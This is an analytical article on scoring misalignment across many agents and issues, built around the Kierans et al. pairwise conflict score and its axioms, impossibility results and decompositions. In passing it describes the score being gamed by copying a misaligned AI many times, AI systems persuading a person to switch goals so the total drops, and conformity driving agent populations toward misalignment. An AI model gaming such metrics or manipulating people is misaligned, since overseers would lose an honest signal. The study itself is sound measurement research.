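# Scoring misalignment among many agents and issues: axioms and impossibility results

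## What an aggregate misalignment score takes in and gives out

An aggregate misalignment score is a single number that measures how strongly the goals of a group's members conflict. The group may include people, AI systems and organisations, and its members may agree on some issues and clash on others. The idea comes from research on the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems act in accordance with human values. Much of that research treats alignment as a relation between one AI system and either one user or humanity as a whole. But humanity has no single set of goals, and a system that serves a shop well may serve the shop's customers badly. Calculating one score for the whole group therefore means combining many separate conflicts, and there is more than one way to combine them.

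Theorems from two older fields, social choice theory and measurement theory, limit what a misalignment score can do. Social choice theory studies how to combine the preferences or interests of many individuals into a collective result. Measurement theory studies which calculations make sense for numbers on a given scale. For example, it makes sense to say that one parcel weighs twice as much as another, but not that 20°C is twice as hot as 10°C. The score in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) is a convenient test case because its formula is short and the paper states most of its assumptions explicitly.

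### Agents, issues, goals and stakes

A 2022 workshop paper by Kierans, Hazan and Dori-Hacohen mentions a child who wants Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, to play "Baby Shark" and a parent who wants to hear something else. The child, the parent and Alexa are the agents, meaning the people, AI systems or organisations whose goals count towards the score. Music is an issue, meaning an area in which agents' goals may conflict (the paper calls this a "problem area"). Suppose the kitchen timer is a second issue.

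Every pair of goals on an issue has a conflict value, which runs from 0 for compatible goals to 1 for mutually exclusive ones. On music, the conflict value between the child's goal and the parent's is 1. If Alexa's goal is to play whatever someone last asked for, its conflict value might be 0 with the child and 0.5 with the parent. On the timer, all three have the same goal, so every conflict value is 0. Each agent also has a stake in each issue, between 0 and 1, which measures how much the issue matters to that agent. In this example, the stakes on music are 0.9 for the child, 0.4 for the parent and 0.1 for Alexa. The full input, called a profile, consists of every agent's goal and stake on every issue and the conflict values between those goals.

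Before a score can be computed, someone has to find out the goals that go into the profile. In a plain-language account that Stuff (2025) reprinted, Kierans suggests using surveys for the human goals but concedes that the goals of AI systems are much harder to learn, because large language models are black boxes. This problem applies to every score that takes goals as input, however well it combines them.

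An aggregate misalignment score gives one number for one profile. Much of social choice theory concerns a different output. A voting rule, for instance, takes each voter's ranking of several options and returns a ranking for the group. If the family voted on three songs, the rule would rank the songs, whereas a misalignment score would give a figure for the family as it stands. Computing the score for three versions of the assistant and sorting the results also produces a ranking, but it ranks whole profiles, and the scores show how far apart they are. A theorem about rankings of options therefore needs some translation before it applies to a score.

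### The contention model

Kierans and colleagues adapted their score from work on public controversy. Jang, Dori-Hacohen and Allan (2017), in *Modeling Controversy within Populations*, asked how likely two people are to hold conflicting stances on a topic if one picks them at random from a population. They called this probability contention. If every stance excludes every other and $G_1, \dots, G_k$ are the groups of people who hold each stance, contention in a population $\Omega$ is

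$$\frac{\sum_{i<j} 2\,|G_i|\,|G_j|}{|\Omega|^2}.$$

People with no stance conflict with nobody but still count in the denominator, so they can lower the score a good deal. *Is Climate Change Controversial?* (Dori-Hacohen, Jang and Allan, 2017), a preprint on the same model, reports contention over the two main candidates in the 2016 U.S. presidential election as 0.89 among voters and 0.31 among all eligible people, an estimated 41.1% of whom did not vote. The score falls because two randomly chosen eligible people both voted with probability 0.589², or about 0.35, and 0.35 times 0.89 is about 0.31.

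Contention also depends on who is asked. Using Pew Research Center polls, Dori-Hacohen and colleagues found low contention over evolution and climate change among U.S. scientists but high contention among U.S. adults in general. Kierans and colleagues likewise define their misalignment score for a particular group on particular issues, so an AI system has no misalignment score of its own.

The 2017 model also accounted for importance. "The Dress", a photograph that went viral because people could not agree on its colours, was, like Brexit, extremely contentious among those who took an interest in it, but it mattered far less. So Jang and colleagues multiplied contention by the share of the population that the topic affects. They tested the product by ranking Wikipedia articles by controversy and comparing the ranking with human judgements, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.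 The results are thin support for weighting conflict by importance, since the multiplication raised the score for contention only from 0.649 to 0.660 and lowered the score for a rival measure from 0.649 to 0.630.

### Building the pairwise conflict score

Kierans and colleagues replace the contention model's stances with goals, include AI systems in the population, give each agent its own stakes and sum over several issues. They also draw two different agents, whereas the contention model could draw the same person twice. They drop the step in which Jang and colleagues rescaled contention so that it could reach 1. As a result, *k* equally common and mutually exclusive goals give a score near (*k* − 1)/*k*.

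The construction starts with a single issue. Take *n* agents and write $c_p(i,j)$ for the conflict value between the goals of agents *i* and *j* on issue *p*. The average over all pairs is

$$\frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} c_p(i,j).$$

Kierans and colleagues interpret each conflict value as the probability that two goals are incompatible. On this reading, the average is the chance that two randomly drawn agents conflict on the issue. For the family and its music, it is (1 + 0 + 0.5)/3 = 0.5.

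The next step, before averaging, is to multiply each pair's conflict value by the geometric mean of the two agents' stakes, which is the square root of their product. For the child and the parent, this mean is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6, and for the parent and Alexa it is √(0.4 × 0.1) = 0.2. The three pairs now contribute 0.6, 0 and 0.1, and the score for music falls to 0.23. Kierans and colleagues still write the result as a probability, but it is now an average of conflict weighted by how much the agents care, rather than the chance that two agents conflict.

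The last step is an ordinary arithmetic mean over the *m* issues. With $w_{ip}$ for the stake of agent *i* in issue *p*, the whole pairwise conflict score is

$$M = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{p=1}^{m} \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} c_p(i,j)\,\sqrt{w_{ip}\,w_{jp}}.$$

The timer contributes 0, so the family ends up at about 0.12.

### A customer, a retailer and a recommender system

Kierans and colleagues apply the formula to a large retailer whose app recommends products. When a customer orders groceries for pickup, the system suggests familiar items and saves time. Late at night, it leads the same customer to buy clearance holiday goods, which the customer regrets and returns. The example has three agents (customer, retailer, recommender system) and two issues (food, household goods). The customer wants convenience at a low price for food and wants to avoid impulse buying for household goods. The retailer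 wants to increase net profits on food and move inventory of household goods. The recommender system aims to maximise the value of the basket at checkout for both issues.

| Issue | Pair | Conflict value | Stakes | Geometric mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Customer, retailer | 0.1 | 0.8, 0.9 | 0.849 | 0.085 |
| Food | Customer, recommender | 0.1 | 0.8, 1.0 | 0.894 | 0.089 |
| Food | Retailer, recommender | 0.1 | 0.9, 1.0 | 0.949 | 0.095 |
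| Household | Customer, retailer | 0.5 | 0.6, 0.7 | 0.648 | 0.324 |
| Household | Customer, recommender | 0.9 | 0.6, 1.0 | 0.775 | 0.697 |
| Household | Retailer, recommender | 0.3 | 0.7, 1.0 | 0.837 | 0.251 |

For the food issue, the products add up to 0.269, and dividing by three gives 0.09. For the household issue, they add up to 1.272, and dividing by three gives 0.42. The mean of the two results is 0.26.

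If every stake were set to 1, the same case would score 0.10 for food, 0.57 for household goods and 0.33 overall, so the stakes lower the overall score by a little under a quarter. More than half of the household goods score comes from one pair, the customer and the recommender system, which no one could tell from the overall score of 0.26.

Kierans and colleagues observe that the result fits their intuition that the three agents are much better aligned on groceries. This is an easy test, because they supply the inputs themselves, without survey or behavioural data, and every conflict value for food is 0.1 while those for household goods run from 0.3 to 0.9. Nearly any formula that rises with conflict would put the two issues in that order.

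### What the model assumes

The paper's formula has three constraints: an agent holds at most one goal per issue, an agent without a goal conflicts with nobody, and every agent is equally likely to be selected. In an appendix to the preprint, Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) discuss where these might fail. The first might fail when a person wants to eat a cookie for pleasure but also wants to avoid the sugar. They propose splitting this into two issues, one for consuming sugar and one for the experience of eating the cookie, but whether such a split is always possible remains an untested hypothesis. The second might fail when an agent aims to persuade others, because it may conflict even with those who have no goal yet. In that case, a user of the score can enter a conflict value above 0. A user could also change the equal chance of selection, but Kierans and colleagues advise against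 it because they want the score to help align AI more fairly.

The appendix lists further assumptions. Conflict is symmetric, so the customer's goal conflicts with the retailer's exactly as much as the retailer's does with the customer's. An agent's stakes may add up to more than 1 across issues, so an agent can care a great deal about every issue. A fixed total for the stakes was tried but dropped because it made the score depend more on the number of issues than on the agents' priorities.

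The score does not distinguish goals that help each other from unrelated goals, because conflict values cannot go below 0. It also ignores power and hierarchy, so it treats a retailer that can reprogram its recommender system the same as a customer who cannot.

The model also uses goals as they stand at one moment. Kierans and colleagues suggest repeating the measurement over time, which would record a change after it happened but not predict one. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, simulated populations of individually aligned AI agents and found that conformity could drive them into stable misaligned states. A low score at the start of such a process would be correct but would not show that misalignment was coming.

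### What the simulations varied

Kierans and colleagues also ran five sets of simulations on artificial populations. With one to five issues and randomly assigned goals, scores varied widely in small groups but converged as the groups grew, to a level that did not depend on the number of issues. Scores were higher when each issue had more mutually exclusive goals. When they moved agents from one goal to another, the score peaked where all goals had equal support and fell as one goal came to dominate. When they varied the conflict values, only the average across issues affected the score. For example, one issue at 0.5 gave about the same score as three issues at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

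In the remaining set, they lowered the stake of one group of agents on one issue. They write that a stake of zero effectively eliminates misalignment on that issue, which is true when the issue has two goals. With four equally common goals, the other three groups still conflict with one another, and the issue's score falls from about 0.75 to about 0.375 under the paper's formula.

These patterns all follow from the algebra, so the simulations check that the formula behaves as intended. They include no outside measure of misalignment that could show the score to be wrong, whereas the test of contention on Wikipedia articles could have failed. The second case study, on autonomous vehicles and pedestrians, has no such measure either.

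### Reasons, axioms and proofs

The preprint's appendix gives reasons for the two kinds of average in the formula. Kierans and colleagues use the geometric mean for stakes because it gives a value between those of the two agents, softens the effect of a pair in which one cares a lot and the other little, is less sensitive to extreme values than the arithmetic mean, and stays on the same scale as the stakes. They use the arithmetic mean over issues because it treats issues equally, lets equal increases and decreases cancel, and fits the idea that each issue adds its own part to the total. The appendix presents the full formula as a theorem with a derivation, but the derivation introduces both means as choices and defends them by intuition.

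The four reasons for the geometric mean don't single it out, because the harmonic mean of two stakes *u* and *v*, 2*uv*/(*u* + *v*), also meets them. In the shopping case, the harmonic mean would give 0.25 overall and the geometric mean gives 0.26, which is too close to help choose between them. But for a pair with stakes of 0.01 and 1, the geometric mean is 0.10 and the harmonic mean is about 0.02, so the pair's conflict counts about five times as much under the geometric mean. Kierans's later work seems to be on other topics. Kierans's publication list has two other papers for 2025, on liability for frontier AI development and on automating norms of reasoning, and neither title suggests a revision of the score.

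Instead of relying on intuition, one can argue from axioms. An axiom is a property that a score must have for every possible profile, including profiles that nobody considered when writing the formula. A characterisation is a proof that exactly one function, or one family of functions, satisfies a given list of axioms. An impossibility result is a proof that no function satisfies the whole list.

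The weighting of a single pair is small enough to show both kinds of proof, although Kierans and colleagues do not give the following argument. Let *f*(*u*, *v*) ≥ 0 be the weight for a pair of agents with stakes *u* and *v*, and impose three axioms:

- Swapping the two agents changes nothing.
- Two agents with the same stake *w* get the weight *w*.
- Multiplying one agent's stake by a factor *t* between 0 and 1 multiplies the weight by some *g*(*t*) ≥ 0, whatever the two stakes were to begin with.

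Two stakes of 1 have a weight of 1, and scaling them down one at a time to *u* and *v* changes the weight to *g*(*u*)*g*(*v*). When both stakes equal *w*, the weight must also be *w*, so *g*(*w*)² = *w* and *g*(*w*) = √*w*. Therefore *f*(*u*, *v*) = √(*uv*), and the geometric mean is the only function that satisfies the listed axioms. The harmonic mean breaks the scaling axiom because halving one stake from 1 to 0.5 reduces the weight by a third if the other agent's stake is 1, but only by a quarter if it is 0.5.

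It seems just as reasonable to require that a conflict count for something whenever at least one of the two agents cares about the issue. The geometric mean fails this requirement, because the geometric mean of 1 and 0 is 0. Since it is the only function that satisfies the original three axioms, no function satisfies all four. The proof does not show which axiom to give up. Someone who thinks that an AI system's indifference should never cancel a person's stake would probably drop the scaling axiom, which would also remove the case for the geometric mean.

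## Equal treatment, monotonicity and population size

Axioms can apply to a whole score as well as to the weight of one pair. Here *F* denotes any aggregate misalignment score, and *F*(*P*) is its value for a profile *P*. The pairwise conflict score fails one of the basic axioms for *F*, although these are so mild that one might expect every sensible score to satisfy them. Fixing this failure has a drawback.

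### Zero for full agreement

If every conflict value in *P* is 0, then *F*(*P*) = 0. This axiom gives the scale the same zero point for any number of agents. The pairwise conflict score satisfies it because every term in the sum has a conflict value as a factor.

A function that gives 0 for every profile satisfies it too. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), a paper on collective control of AI, describes a similar problem with equal treatment, which an AI system can satisfy by ignoring everyone. One way to rule out the constant function is to require a positive score whenever some goals conflict. Hashemi and Endriss use an axiom of this kind for measures of diversity in *Measuring Diversity of Preferences in a Group*, so that only groups with identical preferences get the lowest value. The pairwise conflict score fails the positive-score requirement, because a conflict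 adds nothing to the score if one of the agents has a stake of 0. Kierans and colleagues would probably not see this as a failure, because they treat an agent with no stake in an issue as having no goal on it.

### Anonymity and equal treatment of issues

Let π be any reordering of the agents, and let π*P* be the profile in which agent π(*i*) has the goals and stakes that agent *i* had in *P*. Anonymity requires that *F*(π*P*) = *F*(*P*) for every π. The usual reason, given by Endriss (2026) in *On the Difficulty of Measuring Divisiveness of Proposals under Ranked Preferences*, is that a result should not depend on the identities of the people who report their preferences. The pairwise conflict score satisfies anonymity because it sums over all pairs of agents, and reordering the agents changes only the order of the sum.

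Anonymity permits agents to have different stakes as long as goals and stakes move together when agents swap places. Suppose the parent and Alexa swap places in the family's conflict over music. If each takes on both the goal and the stake of the other, the score for music stays at 0.23. If they swap goals but keep their own stakes, Alexa opposes "Baby Shark" with a stake of only 0.1. The total conflict with the child then has a weight of √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3 instead of 0.6, and the score falls to 0.13. If the score had to stay the same when only the goals moved, a conflict between two agents who care a lot could never count for more than the same conflict between two who hardly care.

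This explains why anonymity looks stricter in work on voting. According to *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), anonymity rules out any weighted voting, even if some of the people rating an AI system's answers are more experienced than others. The paper leaves open whether this democratic norm should apply to AI. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* objects that anonymity rules out extra consideration for people whom an AI system affects more. Both points hold for rules whose only input is each person's preferences, because such rules can give someone extra weight only by name. If the profile also records stakes, a rule can give more weight to a larger stake, whoever has it, without violating anonymity.

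Equal treatment of issues applies the same idea to issues instead of agents. If two issues swap labels, and all their goals, conflict values and stakes move with them, the score stays the same. Social choice theorists call the corresponding axiom for voting rules neutrality. The pairwise conflict score satisfies equal treatment of issues because it takes a plain average over them.

However, the axiom applies only after someone has listed the issues. If the retailer's analyst splits household goods into kitchenware and decorations, with the same conflict values and stakes for both, the overall score in the shopping case rises from 0.26 to 0.31. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that issues are hard to define precisely, particularly when they consist of smaller issues.

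### Monotonicity in conflict and in stakes

Suppose that *P*′ differs from *P* only because one pair's conflict value on one issue is higher. Monotonicity in conflict requires *F*(*P*′) ≥ *F*(*P*). Without it, someone could mistake a worsening conflict for progress. In the pairwise conflict score, raising one conflict value by *d* adds

$$\frac{2d}{m\,n(n-1)}\sqrt{w_{ip}\,w_{jp}},$$

which is never negative. In the shopping case, making the goals of the customer and the recommender system mutually exclusive on household goods (1 instead of 0.9) would add about 0.013 to the overall score.

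Monotonicity in stakes similarly requires that raising one agent's stake must not lower the score, because a conflict matters more when the agents in it care more. The pairwise conflict score satisfies this too, but an ordinary weighted average does not. Suppose three agents each have a stake of 0.5, and two are in total conflict while the third is compatible with both. Dividing the weighted conflict by the sum of the weights gives 0.33. Raising the third agent's stake to 1 lowers this to 0.26, although that agent conflicts with nobody. The pairwise conflict score divides by the number of pairs instead, so it stays at 0.17.

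Hashemi and Endriss also consider a more demanding monotonicity condition, under which diversity should not rise when one member of a group replaces their view with another member's. The pairwise conflict score fails a version of this condition for goals. If three agents share a goal and a fourth has a goal that excludes it, three of the six pairs conflict and the score is 0.5. If one of the three then adopts the fourth's goal, four of the six pairs conflict and the score rises to 0.67.

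The score is better for failing Hashemi and Endriss's axiom. As they observe, any measure that satisfies it must ignore how many people hold each view. The measure may not rise when a 3–1 split becomes a 2–2 split, or when a 2–2 split becomes a 3–1 split, so both splits must get the same value. By the same reasoning, a group of 1,000 with one dissenter would be as misaligned as a group split evenly. Endriss warns against treating any axiom as an absolute requirement, and this one seems reasonable to reject.

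### Continuity

A score is continuous if we can keep its change as small as we like by making the changes in conflict values and stakes small enough. Formally, if the conflict values and stakes in a sequence of profiles *P*₁, *P*₂, … approach those in *P*, then *F*(*P*₁), *F*(*P*₂), … must approach *F*(*P*). The axiom is included because conflict values and stakes are estimates. The share of pairs with a conflict value of at least 0.5 is an example of a score that violates it. On household goods, the customer and the retailer have a conflict value of exactly 0.5, so revising that estimate to 0.49 would cut the share from two thirds to one third.

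The pairwise conflict score is continuous, but the square root makes it very sensitive to stakes near zero. If one agent's stake is 1, raising the other's from 0 to 0.01 increases the pair's weight by 0.1, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.51 increases the weight by only about 0.007. Errors in the stakes of nearly indifferent agents therefore distort the score most, which is a problem if some of those agents are AI systems whose stakes nobody knows how to measure.

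### Copying the whole population

Replication invariance makes groups of different sizes comparable. Let *kP* be the profile with *k* copies of every agent in *P*, each with the original's goals and stakes. The axiom requires *F*(*kP*) = *F*(*P*) for every *k*, since copying everyone leaves the share of agents who hold each goal unchanged.

Two agents with mutually exclusive goals and stakes of 1 have a pairwise conflict score of 1. Now copy each of them once. The four agents form six pairs, of which four conflict and two consist of an agent and its copy. The score falls to 2/3. With three of each it is 0.6, and with more copies it approaches 0.5. The fall occurs because the formula draws two different agents, so that it can never pair an agent with itself but can pair it with its copy. In general, *k* copies of each of *n* agents multiply the score by

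$$\frac{k(n-1)}{kn-1}.$$

For the shopping case, doubling the population lowers the score from 0.26 to 0.21.

The contention model, which can draw the same person twice, avoids this. Jang and colleagues remark in a footnote that allowing repeats makes little difference except in extremely small populations. With 1,000 agents, the two versions differ by 0.1%, but with the three agents in the shopping case, the version without repeats gives a value 50% larger.

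The dependence on size also affects a theorem in the preprint's appendix. Kierans and colleagues call (*k* − 1)/*k* an upper bound on the score for agents who divide evenly among *k* mutually exclusive goals. But the score given by their formula for finite groups always exceeds this value, approaching it as the group grows. With two agents and two goals, the stated bound is 0.5 and the score is 1.

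A weaker axiom requires only that a population scoring at least as high as another still does so after copying enlarges both by the same factor. This is Condition H in *A Multi-Agent Model for Polarization under Confirmation Bias in Social Networks* (2021), which uses it in connection with a polarisation measure by the economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray. The pairwise conflict score satisfies the axiom when the two populations are the same size, but can violate it otherwise. For example, compare two agents whose conflict value is 0.9 with a group of ten in which every pair has a conflict value of 0.8, all with stakes of 1. The two agents score higher, at 0.9 against 0.8. After every agent is copied once, they score 0.60 and the larger group scores 0.76.

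### The repair and its cost

The repair is to draw with replacement, as the contention model does. The score becomes

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{p=1}^{m}\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} c_p(i,j)\sqrt{w_{ip}\,w_{jp}},$$

where the terms with *i* = *j* are 0. This equals the original score times (*n* − 1)/*n*, and copying the population no longer changes it.

A theorem by Bossert, D'Ambrosio and La Ferrara, in *A Generalized Index of Fractionalization*, supports this choice. It concerns measures of diversity that take as input a similarity matrix, a table with a number $s_{ij}$ from 0 to 1 for every two members of a population, where 1 means fully similar. They impose four axioms:

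- Diversity is 0 if everyone is fully similar, and positive if everyone is completely dissimilar.
- Reordering the people changes nothing.
- Each pair's similarity contributes to the total separately from every other pair's (additivity).
- Copying a population of completely dissimilar people changes nothing.

They prove that the only measures that satisfy all four are positive multiples of

$$1-\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}s_{ij}.$$

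Additivity forces the measure to be a weighted sum over pairs plus a constant, and anonymity gives all pairs in a population the same weight. The requirement that the measure be zero under full similarity fixes the constant. The copying axiom then determines how the weight shrinks as the population grows.

We can apply the theorem to a single issue by setting every stake to 1 and defining similarity as one minus the conflict value. The formula then becomes the average with replacement. Bossert and colleagues assume that two fully similar people are equally similar to everyone else. Goals can violate this assumption. For example, the child's goal is compatible with Alexa's, but the child conflicts with the parent more than Alexa does. However, the theorem also holds without the assumption. The average without replacement satisfies three of the four axioms and fails only the one about copying,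 even though that axiom covers only the simplest cases.

The repair lowers scores most in small groups. Two agents in total conflict, such as one user and one AI system, now score 0.5, the highest score a pair can get. When *n* agents all conflict with one another, they score 1 − 1/*n*. The score is also no longer simply the chance that two different agents conflict. Bossert and colleagues accept a maximum that depends on group size because they find it plausible that ten people with nothing in common are more diverse than two.

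Some drawback of this kind is unavoidable, because no score can have all three of these properties: it equals 1 whenever all agents are in total conflict with one another, it satisfies replication invariance, and it rises whenever a conflict between agents with stakes of 1 gets worse. The proof is short, though neither group of researchers gives it. Two opposed agents score 1, so by replication invariance two opposed camps of two must also score 1. If the members of each camp then turn against each other as well, the third property requires the score to rise above 1, but the first requires it to equal 1, because all four agents are now in total conflict.

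The contention model keeps the fixed maximum and replication invariance by dividing its result by (*k* − 1)/*k*, where *k* is the number of stances, but this division makes it violate monotonicity. A population of 1,000 that splits evenly between two stances scores 1. If one person moves to a third stance that conflicts with both, that person keeps their old conflicts and gains 499 new ones. Yet the score drops to 0.75, because the divisor rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

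Replication invariance also doesn't cover copying only some of the agents, which is easy with AI systems. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine an assistant that spawns seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection, and ask whether the result is one agent or eighteen. Suppose the assistant and its user are in total conflict. Counting one assistant gives a pairwise conflict score of 1, and counting eighteen gives 0.11, because most pairs now consist of two copies that agree. If pairs are drawn with replacement, the score still falls, from 0.5 to 0.10. A developer could therefore improve the score by running more copies of a misaligned system. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *New in Draft*, raises the same difficulty for political equality, using the example of an AI person who makes a million duplicates the day before a census.

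### One AI against a thousand people

If 1,000 people agree with one another on an issue and one AI system has a goal that conflicts totally with theirs, 1,000 of the 500,500 pairs conflict. When every agent has a stake of 1, the pairwise conflict score is therefore 2/1001, or about 0.002. The score would be the same if the AI system ran the electricity grid, if it could only print text, or if the dissenter were a person with unusual opinions.

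Kierans and colleagues leave power out of their model and, for fairness, advise against artificially scaling up parts of the population. The shopping case shows what may worry them. Suppose agents are drawn with replacement, and the retailer and the recommender system each come up 45% of the time because they have more power, while the customer comes up 10% of the time. The score for household goods falls from 0.28 to 0.19, mainly because the customer's conflicts count for less. Anyone who used this score as a target would have more reason to please the retailer and less to protect the customer.

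The case for including power is that a conflict does more harm when one side can act on it. Political scientists have had a similar dispute over the ethnolinguistic fractionalisation index, which is the chance that two random people in a country belong to different ethnic groups. Posner, in *Measuring Ethnic Fractionalization in Africa*, objected that the index includes groups that play no independent part in politics. An influential study of African growth described Kenya as having more than 40 ethnic groups, but its explanation of Kenya's economic policy involved only three coalitions. Posner recalculated the index for 42 African countries using only the politically relevant groups, and found that the new version accounted much better for the effect of diversity on growth through government policy.

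Research on civil war points the same way, though not unanimously. Cederman and Girardin (2007), in *Beyond Fractionalization*, argued that the fractionalisation index assumes an unrealistic pattern of contact between individuals, and proposed a measure of ethnic exclusion instead. Fearon, Kasara and Laitin (2007), in *Ethnic Minority Rule and Civil War Onset*, criticised that measure as complex but thought it raised a valuable question about whether civil war is more likely when an ethnic minority controls the state. Wimmer, Cederman and Min, in *Ethnic Politics and Armed Conflict*, found that highly diverse societies were not more prone to conflict, but that states were more likely to face rebellion if they excluded large parts of the population from power on ethnic grounds. *Ethnic dominance and exclusion* (2022) described a widespread belief that power structures often matter more than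 diversity itself. However, Esteban, Mayoral and Ray (2011), in *Ethnicity and Conflict*, found that fractionalisation and two other indices of group division were significantly correlated with conflict.

These studies are about states and armed groups, so they bear on AI only by analogy. Because they test whether an index predicts harm, they give good reason to include power in a score meant to warn of danger, but not in one meant to describe how widely goals conflict. A score of 0.002 fairly describes how widely goals conflict in a group where nearly everyone agrees.

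Even in a score meant as a warning, the obvious way to include power gives misleading results. Suppose that an AI system opposed to everyone has a share *q* of all power, the people split the rest equally, and the formula draws both agents with replacement in proportion to their power. The score is 2*q*(1 − *q*), which peaks when the AI system has half the power and then falls. If the AI system had all the power, the score would be 0, because the formula would only compare the system with itself.

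An alternative is to draw one agent uniformly at random and the other with probability proportional to power. The score then measures how much conflict an average agent faces from those who can act on it. For the 1,000 people and the AI system, the score is (1000*q* + 1 − *q*)/1001, which is close to *q* unless *q* is tiny.

| AI system's share of power | Both draws by power | One equal draw, one by power |
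|---|---|---|
| 1/1001 (equal shares) | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.999 |

The mixed draw satisfies anonymity if the profile records each agent's power and if relabeling the agents reassigns power together with goals and stakes. It also partly answers the fairness objection, since every agent is equally likely to be the one whose exposure to conflict counts. But someone would have to assign a number to the power of each person, company and AI system, and the most powerful agents would benefit from a low estimate of their own power.

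## Splitting the total by group and by issue

To see which conflict to fix first, the retailer needs to split the shopping case's total score of 0.26 into scores for its parts. A score is decomposable if one can compute the total from the scores of its parts. The parts may be groups of agents, such as people and AI systems, or issues, such as food and household goods.

The pairwise conflict score has one term for each pair of agents on each issue, and the terms simply add up. In the shopping case, they contribute the following amounts to the total:

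| Pair | Food | Household goods | Both issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, retailer | 0.014 | 0.054 | 0.068 |
| Customer, recommender | 0.015 | 0.116 | 0.131 |
| Retailer, recommender | 0.016 | 0.042 | 0.058 |
| All pairs | 0.045 | 0.212 | 0.257 |

The conflict between the customer and the recommender system over household goods contributes 0.116 to the score, or 45% of the total. If it disappeared and nothing else changed, the score would fall by exactly that amount, to 0.14.

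### Decomposing inequality and poverty

Economists studied decomposability long before anyone scored misalignment, because they wanted to know how much of a country's inequality lies within its regions and how much between them. Anthony Shorrocks, in *The Class of Additively Decomposable Inequality Measures* (1980), required total inequality to be the sum of two parts. The first is a weighted sum of the inequality within each group. The second is the inequality that would remain if everyone received the mean income of their group. He combined this with some milder axioms: the measure is smooth, treats people equally, is zero only when all incomes are equal, and does not change when the population is copied or all incomes grow by the same factor. The only measures that satisfy the whole list are positive multiples of

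$$\frac{1}{n\,c(c-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\left(\frac{x_i}{\mu}\right)^{c}-1\right],$$

where $x_i$ is the income of person *i*, μ is the mean income and *c* is any constant, with logarithmic formulas in place of this one when *c* is 0 or 1.

The theorem excludes the Gini coefficient, the best-known measure of inequality. The Gini coefficient averages the income gap over all pairs of people, much as the pairwise conflict score averages conflict. When the incomes of two groups overlap, their means do not determine the gaps between members of different groups, so the second part of Shorrocks's sum is wrong. The problem is worse for goals, because a group's goals generally have no mean.

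Poverty is easier to split. James Foster, Joel Greer and Erik Thorbecke, in *A Class of Decomposable Poverty Measures* (1984), took each poor person's shortfall as a fraction of the poverty line, raised it to a power, and averaged the results over the whole population, counting people who aren't poor as 0. National poverty is then the average of regional poverty, weighted by population, with no term for differences between regions. Any measure with this property must be an average of individual values, because the population can be split into groups of one.

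The same step shows that no useful misalignment score can work this way. If the total depended only on the sizes and scores of the groups, two agents could be split into two groups of one, each scoring 0 because a single agent has nobody to conflict with. The total would then be the same whether the two agents agree or are in total conflict, and since it must be 0 when they agree, it would also be 0 when they conflict. Splitting a larger population into single agents would likewise give 0 for every profile. Unlike poverty, which can be measured one person at a time, conflict is a relation between agents, so a misalignment score needs a term for conflict across groups.

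### People and AI systems

Take *h* people and *a* AI systems, with *n* = *h* + *a*. On one issue, let $W_H$ be the average stake-weighted conflict over pairs of people, $W_A$ the average over pairs of AI systems, and *B* the average over mixed pairs. Sorting the pairs into these three kinds turns the pairwise conflict score for the issue into

$$\frac{h(h-1)\,W_H + a(a-1)\,W_A + 2ha\,B}{n(n-1)}.$$

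The first two terms are the within-group part and the last is the between-group part.

Suppose eight people and two AI systems all have stakes of 1 on an issue with two mutually exclusive goals. Six people hold the first goal, while the other two and both AI systems hold the second. Of the 45 pairs, 12 pairs of people and 12 mixed pairs conflict, so the score is 24/45, or 0.53. If the developer gives the AI systems the majority's goal instead, only 4 mixed pairs conflict, and the score falls to 0.36. The disagreement among the people contributes 0.27 either way. Without the split, a developer might spend a lot of effort trying to lower the score further than any change to the AI systems can.

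Even the between-group part is not entirely about the AI systems. Since the people disagree, any goal they could hold on this issue conflicts with someone. One can correct for this in the version of the score that draws pairs with replacement. Let $s_H$ and $s_A$ be the two groups' shares of the population, and compute the three averages with replacement too. The score for the issue then equals

$$s_H W_H + s_A W_A + s_H s_A\,(2B - W_H - W_A).$$

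This is closer to Shorrocks's split, because the last term is zero when the AI systems hold each goal in the same proportions as the people do. With the AI systems on the majority's side, the score is 0.32. Counting mixed pairs attributes 0.08 of that to the division between people and AI systems, but the corrected term attributes only 0.02 to it. With the AI systems on the minority's side, the score is 0.48, of which counting mixed pairs attributes 0.24 to the division and the corrected term 0.18. The corrected term seems the better guide to what is wrong with the AI systems, although, oddly, it can be negative. This happens if two people conflict with each other, two AI systems conflict with each other, and all mixed pairs are compatible. It cannot happen when different goals always exclude each other.

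A falling total can also hide a growing split inside one group. For example, if two people share a goal and two AI systems share an incompatible one, all four person-AI pairs conflict, so the pairwise conflict score is 4/6, or 0.67. If one person then adopts the AI systems' goal, the score among the people rises from 0 to 1 and the score among the AI systems stays at 0, yet the total falls to 0.50. Someone who watched only the total would record an improvement, even if the AI systems had persuaded that person to switch.

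### The same camps or crossing lines

The pairwise conflict score is the mean of the issue scores. This makes splitting by issue look simpler than splitting by group, but adding up issue by issue discards some information.

Suppose four agents each have a stake of 1 in each of two issues, and each issue splits them two against two over mutually exclusive goals. In the first case, agents 1 and 2 oppose agents 3 and 4 on both issues. In the second, agents 1 and 2 oppose agents 3 and 4 on the first issue, but agents 1 and 3 oppose agents 2 and 4 on the second. Four of the six pairs of agents conflict on each issue in both cases, so the score is 2/3 in both. But in the first case four pairs conflict on both issues and two on neither, while in the second two pairs conflict on both issues and four on just one.

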